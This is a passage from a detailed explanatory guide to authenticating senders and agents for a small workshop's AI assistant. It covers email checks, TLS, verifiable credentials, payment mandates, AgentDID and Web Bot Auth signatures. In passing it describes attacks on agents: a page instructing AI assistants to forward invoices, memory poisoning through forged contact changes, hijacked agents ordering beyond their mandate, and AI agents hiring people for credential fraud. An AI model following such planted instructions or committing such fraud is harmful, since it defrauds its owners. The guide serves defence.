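A message from the real merchant can fail these checks too. Suppose the workshop has an old address that forwards mail to its current mailbox. The forwarding server isn't on the merchant's SPF list, so SPF usually fails. The DKIM signature generally survives, and DMARC then passes because it needs only one match. If the merchant relies on SPF alone, the forwarded invoice fails DMARC as well.

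Mailing lists cause more trouble because they often add a footer or change the subject, which breaks the DKIM signature. Herr and Levine report that servers frequently reject list mail with an unmodified From line when the author's domain has a "reject" policy. List software now works around this by changing the From line. For example, a message that Michael Thomas sent to the NANOG list arrived from "Michael Thomas via NANOG", with the list's own address (NANOG 2025). The message can then pass DMARC for the list's domain, but an agent that checks the From address against its known contacts won't recognize Thomas.

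Large providers sometimes reject correctly authenticated emails for reasons unrelated to the sender or the route. Hager and Petrlic studied such rejections and found that temporary errors, not the authentication methods themselves, could cause substantial delivery failures.

For these reasons, Herr and Levine say receiving servers should not reject a message solely because it failed DMARC and the domain's policy is "reject", and should treat it as suspicious if they have no other evidence. The same rule suits an agent. If the merchant's invoice fails DMARC, the assistant can hold it and check with the merchant through a contact detail it already had on file.

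### How widely domains use the checks

Länge and colleagues scanned the 100,000 most popular web domains every day from April to December 2025. The share with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. In the first scan, 51.2% of the valid records gave recipients no protection, because the policy for the domain or its subdomains was "none" or had no effect. Only 26.7% of the valid records had a policy of rejecting every message that failed DMARC checks. About 1% of all records violated the standard, for example by using commas instead of semicolons or giving an invalid address for reports.

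Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, counted DMARC records among the top million domains in July 2026. The most common record, which 58,064 domains published identically, contained only the version number and the policy "none". Berezin thinks people copied this starter policy to satisfy a checklist. Google and Yahoo began requiring a DMARC record from bulk senders in 2024, but accepted "none". A scan of 5.5 million domains in DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) found even lower adoption.

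| Source | Domains | Have a DMARC record | Quarantine or reject all failing mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Länge and colleagues, April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 55.6% | 26% |
| DMARCguard, February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30.4% | 12.8% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top million | 46% | 22% |

Both percentages are shares of all the domains scanned. The three scans use somewhat different definitions of enforcement, and DMARCguard sells services in this field, but in all three, most domains leave forged mail to the recipient's judgement. A small timber merchant is more likely to resemble the average domain in the largest sample than the average in the top 100,000.

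Email authentication looks better when measured by message than by domain, presumably because large companies with well-run systems send most of the mail. TechnologyChecker's *DMARC Adoption Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reproduces figures from Cloudflare, which scans email for its customers. In the third quarter of 2026, 89.3% of messages passed DMARC, 5.5% failed, and 5.3% came from domains with no policy. SPF failed for 15.8%. A failed message may be a forgery or a forwarded newsletter, so the 5.5% is not a spoofing rate, and none of these figures measures how many forged messages reached an inbox.

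Forged mail does get through, sometimes under the recipient's own domain. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes attackers posing as colleagues by abusing Direct Send, a Microsoft 365 feature that lets devices such as office printers send mail without logging in. The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that Microsoft had warned of phishing emails that exploited misconfigured mail routing to appear to come from inside the organisation. An assistant should therefore require a DMARC pass for messages that appear to come from its owner's address, just as it would for any other message.

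A DMARC policy of "none" affects what the mail server does with a message that fails the check, but the server can still write "dmarc=fail" in the header. An agent that reads the header can therefore catch a forged invoice that the spam filter let through.

### How a mailbox service for agents applies the checks

AgentMail is a company that provides mailboxes for AI agents. AgentMail's *Why are my emails not showing up?* sets out what happens to incoming mail:

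| SPF and DKIM results | What AgentMail does |
|---|---|
| Both pass | Delivers the message |
| One passes and the sender has not set up the other | Delivers the message |
| Both are missing | Delivers the message with the label "unauthenticated" |
| Either one fails | Drops the message without telling the sender |

AgentMail also drops messages that fail DMARC, unless the sender's policy is "none". It delivers mail with no authentication because some legitimate senders don't provide any, but labels that mail so the agent knows nobody has checked the address.

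Dropping a message when either check fails is stricter than DMARC, which needs only one match. A forwarded invoice with a failed SPF check and a valid signature would pass DMARC, but AgentMail would discard it. Cloudflare's figures imply that at least 5% of all messages failed SPF but passed DMARC, even if every message that failed DMARC or had no policy also failed SPF. AgentMail would drop all of those if it counts failures as Cloudflare does. The sender gets no notice, and the sending server may report a successful delivery, so an agent waiting for a reply could wrongly conclude that the merchant had ignored it.

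AgentMail's published rules are also too lenient in one case. Suppose the merchant's DMARC policy is "none" and a thief sends an invoice from his own server, signed for thief.example, with the merchant's address in the From line. SPF and DKIM both pass for the thief's domain. DMARC fails, but AgentMail ignores the failure because of the merchant's policy. Under these rules, the forged invoice would arrive as authenticated mail. A harness that uses such a service should check the DMARC result itself rather than rely on the absence of a warning label.

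### Separating a known contact from a stranger

Once the harness has verified that the domain is genuine, it can look for the sender in the workshop's records. It should compare the whole address exactly and ignore the display name. If only the domain matches and it belongs to one firm, such as merchant.example, the sender probably works there and may be a new clerk. A domain match is useless for free mail providers, because anyone can open an account with them.

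When an address matches the workshop's records, messages the workshop sent to it are better evidence of a relationship than messages received from it, because a stranger can create a history of received mail by writing repeatedly. If the records contain no earlier exchange, the harness should tell the model that this is a first contact. Every new customer triggers this flag, so it isn't a sign of dishonesty by itself, but it is a warning when the message claims to come from someone the workshop knows. *PiMRef* uses a similar comparison, raising an alarm when the identity claimed in an email doesn't fit the domain that sent it.

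| What the harness finds | What the sender probably is |
|---|---|
| DMARC pass, address on record | The known contact, or someone in control of that mailbox |
| DMARC pass, new address at a known firm's domain | A new person at that firm; a stranger until someone confirms it |
| DMARC pass, new address, no claim to be known | An ordinary stranger |
| DMARC pass, new domain, a known contact's name | An impostor, or a contact who has changed address |
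| DMARC fail, address on record | Unknown; ask through another route |

Even an exact match can't rule out a stolen mailbox, so the harness should also look for changes in what the contact asks for. A thief may set a separate reply address so that answers go to him while the From line still shows the merchant. If the reply address is new, the assistant should write to the one on record. A new bank account is the most important change to catch, because a mistake can cost the whole payment. The harness can compare the account number on each invoice with the last one the workshop paid. If they differ, someone should call the merchant on a number from an older document, because a thief could have put his own number in the new email and could answer any reply to it.

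Checking a sender against contact records is unreliable if a stranger can edit those records. A message might ask the agent to note that the merchant's accounts department has moved to a new address. If the agent stores that in its memory, the next invoice from the new address will match a known contact. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* describes how an agent can silently turn outside text into memory that it later trusts. It also explains that email authentication shows whether a domain authorised a message, but not whether the agent should remember its contents. New addresses and bank accounts should therefore enter the contact record only with the owner's approval, and the harness should add message history from its own log of sent and received mail.

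### When the agent visits a website

When the assistant opens the merchant's website to look up a price, it is the visitor, and needs to know that it has reached the right domain. Addresses that begin with "https" use TLS (Transport Layer Security), which checks this in four steps:

1. The assistant's software connects and asks for merchant.example.
2. The server sends a certificate from a certificate authority, tying a public key to merchant.example.
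3. The software checks that it trusts the authority, that the certificate hasn't expired, and that the certificate lists the exact domain it asked for.
4. The server signs data from this particular connection with the matching private key, which a thief who has only copied the certificate lacks.

If all four steps succeed, the connection leads to a server that holds a key certified for that domain, and nobody along the way can read or change the traffic unnoticed. The certificate usually doesn't show who owns the domain, because the issuing authority normally checks only that the applicant controls it, for example by having them place a given value in its DNS records. The owner of a lookalike domain can pass that test and get a valid certificate. Some certificates also include the name of an organisation that the authority has verified, but the standard check doesn't compare that name with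 anything.

The domain in the certificate is useful only if the assistant knows which domain it meant to reach. It should take the address of the merchant's payment page from the workshop's records, not from a link in an email. A site can redirect visitors to another site, so once the page has loaded, the harness should check again that the domain matches.

A certificate also does not identify who wrote the text on a page. The page that told AI assistants to forward their invoices could have had a valid certificate, and a customer review on the merchant's site arrives over the same protected connection as the price list.

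Genuine sites also fail the certificate check, most often because someone forgot to renew a certificate. Some company networks inspect traffic by substituting their own certificate, which the agent's software will reject unless an administrator has set it to trust the company's certificate authority. An agent that can run commands may be able to turn off the check, but it would then have no evidence about which server it had reached. It should instead report the failure and send no passwords or payment details to that site.

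## Credentials issued by third parties

The assistant can learn little from the email and domain checks about a person who writes for the first time from a free email account. But someone else may know her and can sign a statement about her that the assistant can check. Such a statement is called a credential. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parties involved. The *issuer* makes and signs the statement. The *holder* keeps it, usually in an app called a wallet. The *verifier* asks for it and checks it. In the cases below, the verifier is the workshop assistant's harness.

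### One presentation, step by step

Suppose the workshop gives a trade discount to the staff of three architecture firms. A stranger asks for it through the web form but doesn't want to give her name. Her firm has issued her a credential containing her name, employee number, start date and the fact that she works there, along with an expiry date and a public key. The matching private key stays in her phone.

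1. The harness asks for proof of employment and sends a nonce, the fresh value that prevents replay.
2. Her wallet shows her the request. If she agrees, it sends the credential and uses the private key to sign the nonce together with the workshop's name.
3. The harness checks the firm's signature on the credential.
4. It checks that the issuer is one of the three firms. Anyone can generate a key and sign a credential, so a valid signature from an unknown issuer is worth no more than a claim.
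5. It checks the expiry date.
6. It looks for the credential in the firm's list of revoked ones, in case she has left the job early. Downloading the whole list keeps the firm from learning whose credential the workshop is checking.
7. It checks the signature on the nonce against the public key in the credential. A thief who has only copied the credential fails here.

A successful credential check shows that the issuing firm made the statement about the holder of a particular key, and that someone with that key responded just now. Ordinary code can run the whole check. If the stranger only writes that she has a verified credential, or pastes in a picture of one, the model has only her unverified claim.

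### Proving employment without giving a name

The workshop needs to know that she works for the firm, but it doesn't need her name. Selective disclosure lets her show one fact and withhold the others. SD-JWT, a credential format that the IETF published as a standard in November 2025, does this with hashes. A hash is a short string computed from some data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody can feasibly work out the data from the hash.

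When the firm issues the credential, its software adds a different random value, called a salt, to each fact and computes

*hash* = H(*salt*, *label*, *value*).

The firm then signs the list of hashes. To prove her employment, the wallet sends the signed list and the salt, label and value for that one fact. The harness computes the hash and looks for it in the list. Her name appears in the list only as a hash. If that hash were unsalted, the workshop could hash every name on the firm's website and see which one matched.

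Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, points out that two shops that compare records can recognise the same holder even when her name is hidden, because the signed part of the credential looks the same each time. If the issuer supplies many copies and the wallet uses each one only once, the shops can't link her visits this way, but an issuer that colludes with one of them still can. A stronger method is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the wallet prove that it holds a validly signed credential without showing it. One such scheme, Longfellow, takes under a second on a phone, though its published version still reveals at least one fact.

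The firm's identity can also reveal who she is, especially if it has only two employees. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes a remedy called issuer hiding, in which the holder proves that her issuer belongs to a set the verifier has chosen. The workshop would learn that she works for one of the three firms, which is all its discount rule requires.

### Driving licences and the EU wallet

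The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes Verifiable Credentials, a general format for credentials such as degrees, licences and passports. The format specifies how to express a credential, but each verifier decides which issuers to trust. Mobile driving licences use a different format, the mobile document (mdoc). Chrome now lets a website request a credential from a wallet on the same device, through an interface that the W3C is still standardising.

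European Union law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital identity wallet, holding identity data unique to each person, by 24 December 2026. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that three of the 27 countries had delivered one by September. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), a Latvian official said in December that practically no country would meet the deadline, and the European Commission was still working on the certification requirements.

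Even with the wallets in place, the workshop would have to register before its assistant could ask a customer for her identity data, because, as Porcelli explains, only a registered organisation may send a request to an EU wallet. In the EU's separate age-verification scheme, a dedicated provider turns the identity data into proofs of age that any shop or other site may check without registering.

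*EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, sees these wallets as a foundation of trust for AI agents. The law behind the wallets was written for citizens, as Otsuka and colleagues note, so a wallet can identify the person behind an agent but doesn't give the agent a ready-made identity of its own.

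### Credentials that prove only personhood

Sometimes the workshop doesn't care who a customer is, only that she hasn't already claimed a discount limited to one per person. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a credential for this purpose, with two requirements:

- *A limit on credentials.* Each issuer gives a person at most one, and takes steps against transfer and theft, such as expiry or regular re-authentication.
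- *Unlinkable pseudonyms.* The holder appears to each service under a different pseudonym. The workshop can tell that the same pseudonym has come back, but it can't match her to a pseudonym elsewhere, even with the issuer's help.

Adler and colleagues base the proposal on their claim that AI systems cannot pass as people offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer could, for instance, give one credential to each holder of a tax number. Adler and colleagues want several issuers because a single one would have too much power over people's access to services.

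Several issuers also mean several credentials per person. Porcelli gives the resulting limit for a similar design. If a site accepts a set of issuers *I*, and issuer *i* gives each person *k*ᵢ single-use tokens per period, one person can appear on that site as at most

*N* ≤ Σ *k*ᵢ, summed over the issuers in *I*,

different visitors in that period. With three issuers and one token from each, a customer could claim the workshop's discount three times. The limit also assumes that the issuers are honest and that a person can have only one pseudonym with each. The current EU wallet design fails the second condition, because a user can delete a pseudonym and get another.

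Several projects resemble the 2024 proposal. World, a private operator, says it has verified about 18 million people by scanning their irises. PACT, which Mozilla announced in June 2026, would put anonymous credentials in the browser, based on something scarce such as an account, a subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these are no harder for an attacker to get than for an honest user. A draft protocol called x401 lets any site ask a wallet for a credential, but in the EU every such site would have to register. Under Porcelli's own plan, one registered issuer would check the wallet and issue anonymous tokens, which sites could accept without registering.

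A personhood credential establishes that a person vouches for the counterparty, but not that a person is at the keyboard. The holder can pass her token to a program, and Porcelli deliberately allows this within the holder's quota. Behavioural tests try to determine whether the counterparty is a bot.

### Credentials that say what an agent may do

A delegation credential states what an agent may do for someone. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) calls its version a mandate, which Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes as a record of who may do what, for whom and within what limits. Google has contributed AP2 to the alliance, which says a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa is developing specifications for purchases by agents.

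Suppose the workshop's regular customer tells her shopping agent to buy an oak dining table this week for at most €1,500, and won't be there when it pays. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates, one for what to buy and one for how to pay. A trusted screen, which must not depend on a language model, shows them to her for approval. The signed mandates include her limits, the agent's public key and, ideally, an expiry date no later than the task needs.
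2. The agent chooses a table. The workshop's system sends it a signed checkout with the item and price.
3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for this exact purchase with its own key, tied to the checkout by a hash.
4. The company that supplies her payment details checks the payment mandates against her limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The workshop receives that credential and the mandates for the table. It checks the signatures, the hash and her conditions on the purchase, then returns a signed receipt.

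The agent may show each party only the conditions that party needs to check. The buyer's budget belongs in the payment mandate, so the workshop can sell her a table without learning how much more she would have paid. AP2 treats any agent as a possible attacker and requires these checks to run in deterministic code, even when a language model handles the conversation.

An agent must not reuse an open mandate unless a merchant has rejected the first attempt, but this rule is harder to enforce. A hijacked agent could order tables from two workshops, and neither would see the other's order. The payment company is better placed to catch the second order because it receives both payments.

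AP2 does not currently cover delegation from one agent to another. OAuth, the standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password, handles a single delegation well, but Otsuka and colleagues find that it does not support chains of delegations. The group that maintains OAuth is discussing changes for agents, but Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, cautions that the proposals are not yet accepted standards.

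### From unknown bot to a known person's agent

Without the mandate, the workshop should classify the shopping agent as a bot and a stranger. If the customer signed the mandate with a key that the workshop recorded during an earlier purchase, the harness can connect the bot to her. The workshop should then classify it as a bot acting for a known contact, within limits that she set, and the workshop knows whom to ask if something goes wrong.

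Other credentials take the workshop only part of the way:

| What the bot presents | What the workshop can conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing | An unknown bot |
| A personhood credential | Some real person vouches for it; the workshop can exclude that person's pseudonym after abuse |
| A mandate signed by a trusted agent provider | The provider says that one of its users authorised the purchase, and may be able to say who |
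| A mandate signed with a known customer's key | That customer's agent, for the purchase she described |

AP2 allows both kinds of mandate in the table. A signature on a single web request, by contrast, can identify the bot's operator but not the customer. Adler and colleagues accept that a personhood credential is not enough when a site needs to know an agent's specific principal.

### AgentDID

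In *AgentDID*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system for deals between AI agents that have never met and share no login provider. Each agent has a decentralised identifier, or DID, which points to a public record of its keys. The record sits on a blockchain, a ledger kept jointly by many computers, so no single company hands out the identifiers. An issuer then tests the agent and signs credentials about it. To check whether the agent runs on the claimed model, the issuer looks for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, in the agent's text. The issuer also tests the agent's tools and runs benchmarks. A sample credential records a score of 0.785 on the AgentBench benchmark.

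When two agents meet, the first sends a nonce and the second returns its credentials with a signature. The published procedure checks the issuer, the expiry date and whether the credential matches its holder, but not whether the credential has been revoked.

AgentDID then tests the agent's current condition in two ways. It gives the agent a small task with a deadline, such as summarising a passage, looking up the date and computing the passage's hash. It also has both agents hash their records of the conversation. If the hashes differ, one of the agents has lost or changed part of its record.

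In the threat model, an attacker who can control the network and any number of agents tries to impersonate an agent or make one misreport its state. Xu and colleagues prove that either attack succeeds with only negligible probability if the cryptography and the watermark are sound. They also assume that the issuers and the people who set up the agents behave correctly, so the proof doesn't cover a dishonest issuer.

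The proof is weaker for the test task than for the signatures. In the working system, a language model judges whether the answer fits the tools' output, and the proof doesn't account for that model's mistakes. An agent might also pass the task to a more capable agent and return that agent's answer. The experiments measured time and cost but included no attacks, so they give no rate of false acceptance.

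| Operation | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Registering an agent, once | 15.37 seconds and about $0.88 |
| Checking identity and credentials | about 6.5 seconds |
| Test task | about the same again |
| Comparing conversation records | under 1 second |
| Whole exchange | about 13.5 seconds |

The registration ran on a test network, and the dollar figure is based on average prices from the main Ethereum blockchain. The total time barely changed between one pair of agents and fifty pairs at once. Most of the identity check was spent waiting for the blockchain. Thirteen seconds hardly matters for an order of oak, but it would be a nuisance for an agent that deals with hundreds of others in an hour.

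### Lending, selling and theft

A credential still passes every check when its holder lends out her phone or takes money to sign on someone else's behalf. This happened on a large scale in Idena, a network that verified people with live tests. It broke up into hidden pools whose operators at best paid participants for access to their keys. Porcelli cites research showing that 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts by May 2022. Porcelli also cites a marketplace where AI agents hire humans for tasks that include credential fraud, at a median price of $25.

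Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever one credential can open unlimited accounts. They propose limiting how often a credential works at each service and requiring holders to re-authenticate periodically. Cryptographers have also designed tokens that let a buyer steal the seller's secret, which would make selling one risky, but no standard includes them. For now, a limit mainly makes cheating more expensive, so it should work fairly well for protecting a €10 discount but poorly for a €500 one.

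### Which issuers to believe

An issuer that signs credentials without checking can let in any number of impostors, and every verifier that trusts the issuer will accept them. Verifying the signatures won't expose the impostors, because the signatures are genuine. Shared lists of approved issuers help, as in the EU's age-verification scheme, but someone has to decide which issuers to include and how quickly to remove bad ones. Porcelli counts this among the unsolved problems in his own design.

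A small business's task is easier if it trusts each issuer only for facts that issuer is in a position to know. An architecture firm, for example, can confirm who works there, but it has no special knowledge of whether an employee pays her bills, so the agent's harness should ignore a credential from the firm saying that she does.

### Exclusion and anonymity

Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identification and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. A state can also withhold or revoke credentials to silence people. Under Porcelli's design, a person whose credential was revoked could not get new tokens but could still use those already issued until the period ended.

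Verifiers also reduce anonymity if they ask for more information than they need. In US states that require age checks, one provider serves over 60% of the sites that perform them, and it often collects face photographs, government IDs and the name of the site being visited. Flanagan (2026) raises a further difficulty with agents in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, which asks what identifying an agent means for the people it acts for. For example, a mandate that makes a shopping agent traceable also makes its user's shopping traceable.

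Adler and colleagues reply that unlinkable pseudonyms reveal far less than an identity check, and that exclusion is less likely if services keep credentials optional. But they also expect that once trustworthy people present credentials for their agents, others will read the absence of one as a bad sign, which could make an optional credential compulsory in practice. The workshop can avoid adding to that pressure by asking for a credential only when a request depends on it.

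### Old facts and present conduct

A credential may still pass a check after it has stopped being true, for example if an architect resigned this morning and her firm has not yet updated its revocation list. Short expiry dates reduce the time a credential can be out of date, but they require more frequent renewal. The problem is greater for an AI agent, because its operator can replace the model the day after an issuer tested it. Ramil and colleagues propose comparing an agent's behaviour over time with a registered profile, which could reveal the replacement even if a compromised issuer had approved the new model.

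A mandate helps even if a malicious page has misled the agent, because the harness can compare the order with the mandate's limits. If the customer authorised one dining table and her agent asks for six wardrobes, the workshop can refuse without working out what went wrong.

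## Signed requests from other agents

A program may visit the workshop's website without a credential from the customer who sent it. The company that runs the program can still sign the program's requests, so that the workshop can recognise that company's agents when they return. A web request is the message a browser or other program sends to a site to open a page or submit a form. It starts with headers, which are lines of text about the request and its sender.

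### User-Agent strings, IP addresses and shared secrets

A program names itself in the User-Agent header, and it can give any name. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, Meunier and Major (2026) point out that even honest agents have a reason to give another name. An agent that drives a Chromium browser may want to look like Chromium so that pages display properly.

An IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, is harder to fake. But many agents run on rented cloud computers, and the cloud company shares its addresses among customers and reassigns them. An address on the workshop's list of welcome bots could soon belong to somebody else. An agent company could buy its own block of addresses, but that is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

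A shared secret is a password that the agent sends with each request. It works for two firms that already deal with each other. But an agent that visits thousands of sites would have to agree on a secret with each one. If it used the same secret everywhere, any site could impersonate the agent to the others.

### Web Bot Auth

Web Bot Auth replaces these identifiers with a digital signature on each request. Cloudflare, a company whose network handles traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare was accepting the signatures that July, more than a year before an IETF working group adopted the specification. In early September 2026, the latest version in the IETF's revision history was 00, dated 1 September. It is a draft, so details may change.

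Suppose a customer's booking agent, run by a company at agent.example, asks for a showroom visit on Friday. With the long values shortened, its request might look like this:

```
POST /showroom-visits HTTP/1.1
Host: workshop.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig");
    created=1796461200;
    expires=1796464800;
    keyid="poqkLGiy...";
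    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:RdNFx5Bj...:

day=Friday
```

Three of the headers belong to Web Bot Auth. Signature-Agent gives the address where the operator publishes its public keys, Signature-Input lists what the signature covers and its parameters, and Signature holds the signature itself.

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `POST /showroom-visits` | The agent is submitting a form to this page |
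| `sig` | A label that ties the three headers together |
| `"@authority"` | The signature covers the site's name, workshop.example |
| `"signature-agent";key="sig"` | The signature also covers the address in Signature-Agent |
| `created`, `expires` | 9:00 and 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, counted in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `keyid` | A hash of the public key, which shows the site which key to use |
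| `tag` | Marks the signature as one made for Web Bot Auth |
| `day=Friday` | The contents of the form, which the signature does not cover |

To make the signature, the agent's software writes a short text with one line for each covered item and its value. A last line lists the covered items again with the two times, the key ID and the tag. The software signs that text with its private key. The workshop's server then does the following:

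1. It reads the address in Signature-Agent. At this stage the address is only a claim, because the sender chose it.
2. It fetches the list of public keys from a fixed path on that domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, unless it has a recent copy. The connection uses TLS, so the server knows that the list came from agent.example.
3. It picks the key that matches the key ID.
4. It rebuilds the short text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
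5. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The server is fetching an address that a stranger supplied, so Meunier and Major recommend limiting the size of the reply and the waiting time, and blocking addresses inside the site's own network.

They also ask sites to distinguish three results. A request is *verified* if everything matches, *invalid* if the signature or the times are wrong, and *unverified* if the server could not get the information it needed, for example because agent.example was offline. Treating unverified requests as forgeries would make every agent from that company look like an impostor during an outage.

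### Why the server must store the key with its address

A server that stores keys by key ID alone will accept forged requests. Suppose a thief publishes his own key at thief.example and sends the server a properly signed request. The server fetches his key and stores it. He then sends another request that gives https://agent.example as its address but carries his own key ID and signature. The server already has a key with that ID, so it doesn't fetch one from agent.example. The signature matches the stored key, and the server records the request as coming from agent.example.

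The company at agent.example can't detect or stop this, because nobody asks its server for keys. Meunier and Major therefore require the receiving server to look up the address and key ID together. It would find no key with the thief's ID under agent.example, fetch the current list from that address, and determine that the thief's key isn't on it.

Tying identity to the address also lets a company replace its keys and still be recognised by sites. The company publishes the new key beside the old one for a while, then removes the old one. The draft has no way to revoke a stolen key at once. The company can remove the key from its list, but each site may keep accepting it until the site's saved copy of the list expires, which takes up to a day for the sample list in the draft.

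### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at agent.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major explicitly exclude three further conclusions:

- *Who operates the agent.* The address is a name that someone controls. A lookalike domain can publish keys and sign perfectly well, just as it can get a valid certificate.
- *Whether the agent is benign.* An honest company's agent may have read a malicious page, and a dishonest company can sign too.
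- *Whether the request is authorised.* The signature doesn't show that a customer asked for the visit, and the draft leaves the authentication of human users and delegation to other specifications.

The last limit applies even when two programs sign the same request. In the draft's example, a user's agent signs part of a request and hands it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature over the agent's. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

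A signature is therefore most useful for recognising a returning party. The first signed request from agent.example comes from a stranger. After a year of bookings that customers kept, the workshop can treat the operator as a known contact, even if every customer behind it is new. The draft is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise their software, and it doesn't try to stop an operator with a bad record from abandoning its address and starting again under another.

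Some site operators keep checking a bot's behaviour after they have verified its identity. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) describes a system that tests whether the bots on its approved list obey each site's published preferences and slow down when a site tells them to. According to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, a bot that abuses that trust loses its verified status. To keep a record of a bot's behaviour, an operator must be able to identify the bot, and a signature provides an identity that other bots can't easily use.

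### Reusing a copied signature

The booking agent's signature covers the site's name and the agent's address, the minimum the draft requires. It does not cover the page, the type of request or the contents of the form. Anyone who copies the three headers can attach them to a different request to workshop.example, and the signature will still pass until 10:00.

Suppose the workshop's server logs full requests, and a thief reads the log at 9:20. He copies the headers into new requests that book every free visit in December. The server finds the right key, the signature matches, and it doesn't expire for another forty minutes, so the server records every booking under agent.example. The thief could also have resent the original request with a different day.

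The copy is useless at any other site because the signature covers the name workshop.example. TLS also stops outsiders from reading the headers in transit, so the thief has to get them at one end or from a proxy, a computer that passes requests along. A dishonest employee of a proxy company could copy them there.

An agent can narrow what a copy is good for by signing more of the request:

| What the signature covers | What a copy can do before it expires |
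|---|---|
| The site's name | Make any request to the site |
| Also the type of request and the page | Make the same type of request to that page, with different contents |
| Also the search terms in the address and a hash of the contents | Repeat exactly the same request |
| Also a nonce that the site accepts only once | Nothing |

Meunier and Major recommend the narrower signatures but don't require them. Most automated requests only fetch a page and have no contents to protect, and an agent that had to hash everything it sent would need to hold large uploads in memory first. Nonces add work for the site, which has to store every one it has received and share that record among all its servers.

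The remaining control is the expiry time. The draft recommends no more than 24 hours, which gives a thief up to a day to reuse a stolen signature. Cloudflare suggests about a minute because, as Rijo explains, it doesn't check for repeated nonces. A site can also refuse a request and ask for a new signature that includes a nonce. For the workshop, a signature over the site's name is enough for showing a price list. Before accepting a booking, the server should require a signature that covers the page and the contents and expires after about a minute.

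### Who signs and who does not

Several large companies sign at least some of their agents' requests. Rijo's account gives this picture for September 2026:

| Software | What it signs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | Its outgoing requests |
| Google-Agent | A subset of its requests, in what Google calls an experiment |
| Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents | Browser traffic, with one key for the whole service |

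Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, but an agent's operator must first register its list of keys. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes a separate list of "signed agents", which site owners can allow or block as a group. Vercel, Shopify and Stytch also support the protocol. In October 2025, Cloudflare, Visa and Mastercard built two systems for agents' card payments on it. Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and the domain names registered for them, and to treat signatures as supplementary. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents and worked with Cloudflare on the scheme, compares it to a passport, which is useful only where it is accepted.

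These names don't show how much traffic is signed. Rijo puts machines' share of web requests at about 57%, and Meunier and Major write that most requests are unsigned. Both statements could be true whether almost no bots sign or a large majority do. Google signs only some requests, so an unsigned request from Google-Agent can be genuine, and the workshop can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature alone.

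The scheme works poorly for agents that run on the user's own device. When the workshop's regular customer lets an agent control her browser, its requests come from her connection and her session, and there is no obvious key to sign them with. The agent's developer can't safely put the same private key in every copy of the software, because any user could extract it and sign as the developer. Giving each user a separate key would avoid that problem, but Meunier and Major warn that sites can use a key tied to one person to track her. The workshop should therefore expect signatures mainly from agents that run on a company's servers, and very few from agents in customers' browsers.

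### Many users behind one signed agent

An agent service may act for thousands of people under one signature. If one customer uses the service to book every Saturday visit under false names, the workshop can tell only that the requests came from agent.example. Blocking that address would turn away all the service's other customers, including, in Cloudflare's example, people who only want to order a pizza.

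Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), published on 5 November, treats this as a general problem with programs that stand between a site and its users. Rijo (2026) summarises its case in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Sites used to be able to block such programs and ask people to visit directly, but that won't work if most visits come through agents. Cloudflare gives no figure for how close that point is. It wants sites to be able to recognise a user who comes through an agent and hold that user responsible, as if the user had visited directly. It also announced a coalition to take the work to standards bodies, but did not name its members.

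In the meantime, Cloudflare offers its customers a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the others. Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026) described the identifier on 2 October, before the November announcement, as a tool for investigating account abuse. Cloudflare's servers generate it as traffic passes through them, so the site doesn't have to rely on the agent's operator to report who its users are.

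As its name suggests, the identifier is presumably a hash of something that identifies the account, such as a login name. If so, it is a pseudonym of the kind NIST describes, but a visitor who books through a form without logging in would have no account to hash, and a blocked user could open a new account. Sites that don't use Cloudflare wouldn't get the identifier.

An agent service could also give its users separate keys. Amazon plans to do this for individual AgentCore customers, which would let a site tell one business's agents from another's. Doing the same for individual shoppers would bring back the tracking problem. If the workshop needs to know which customer is behind a particular purchase, a mandate signed by that customer is better evidence than either kind of key.

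### Signed agent descriptions

Agents that work together directly rather than through web forms often share a description of themselves. In Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for such exchanges, this description is called an Agent Card. It lists the agent's name, provider, address and skills, and the publisher can sign it.

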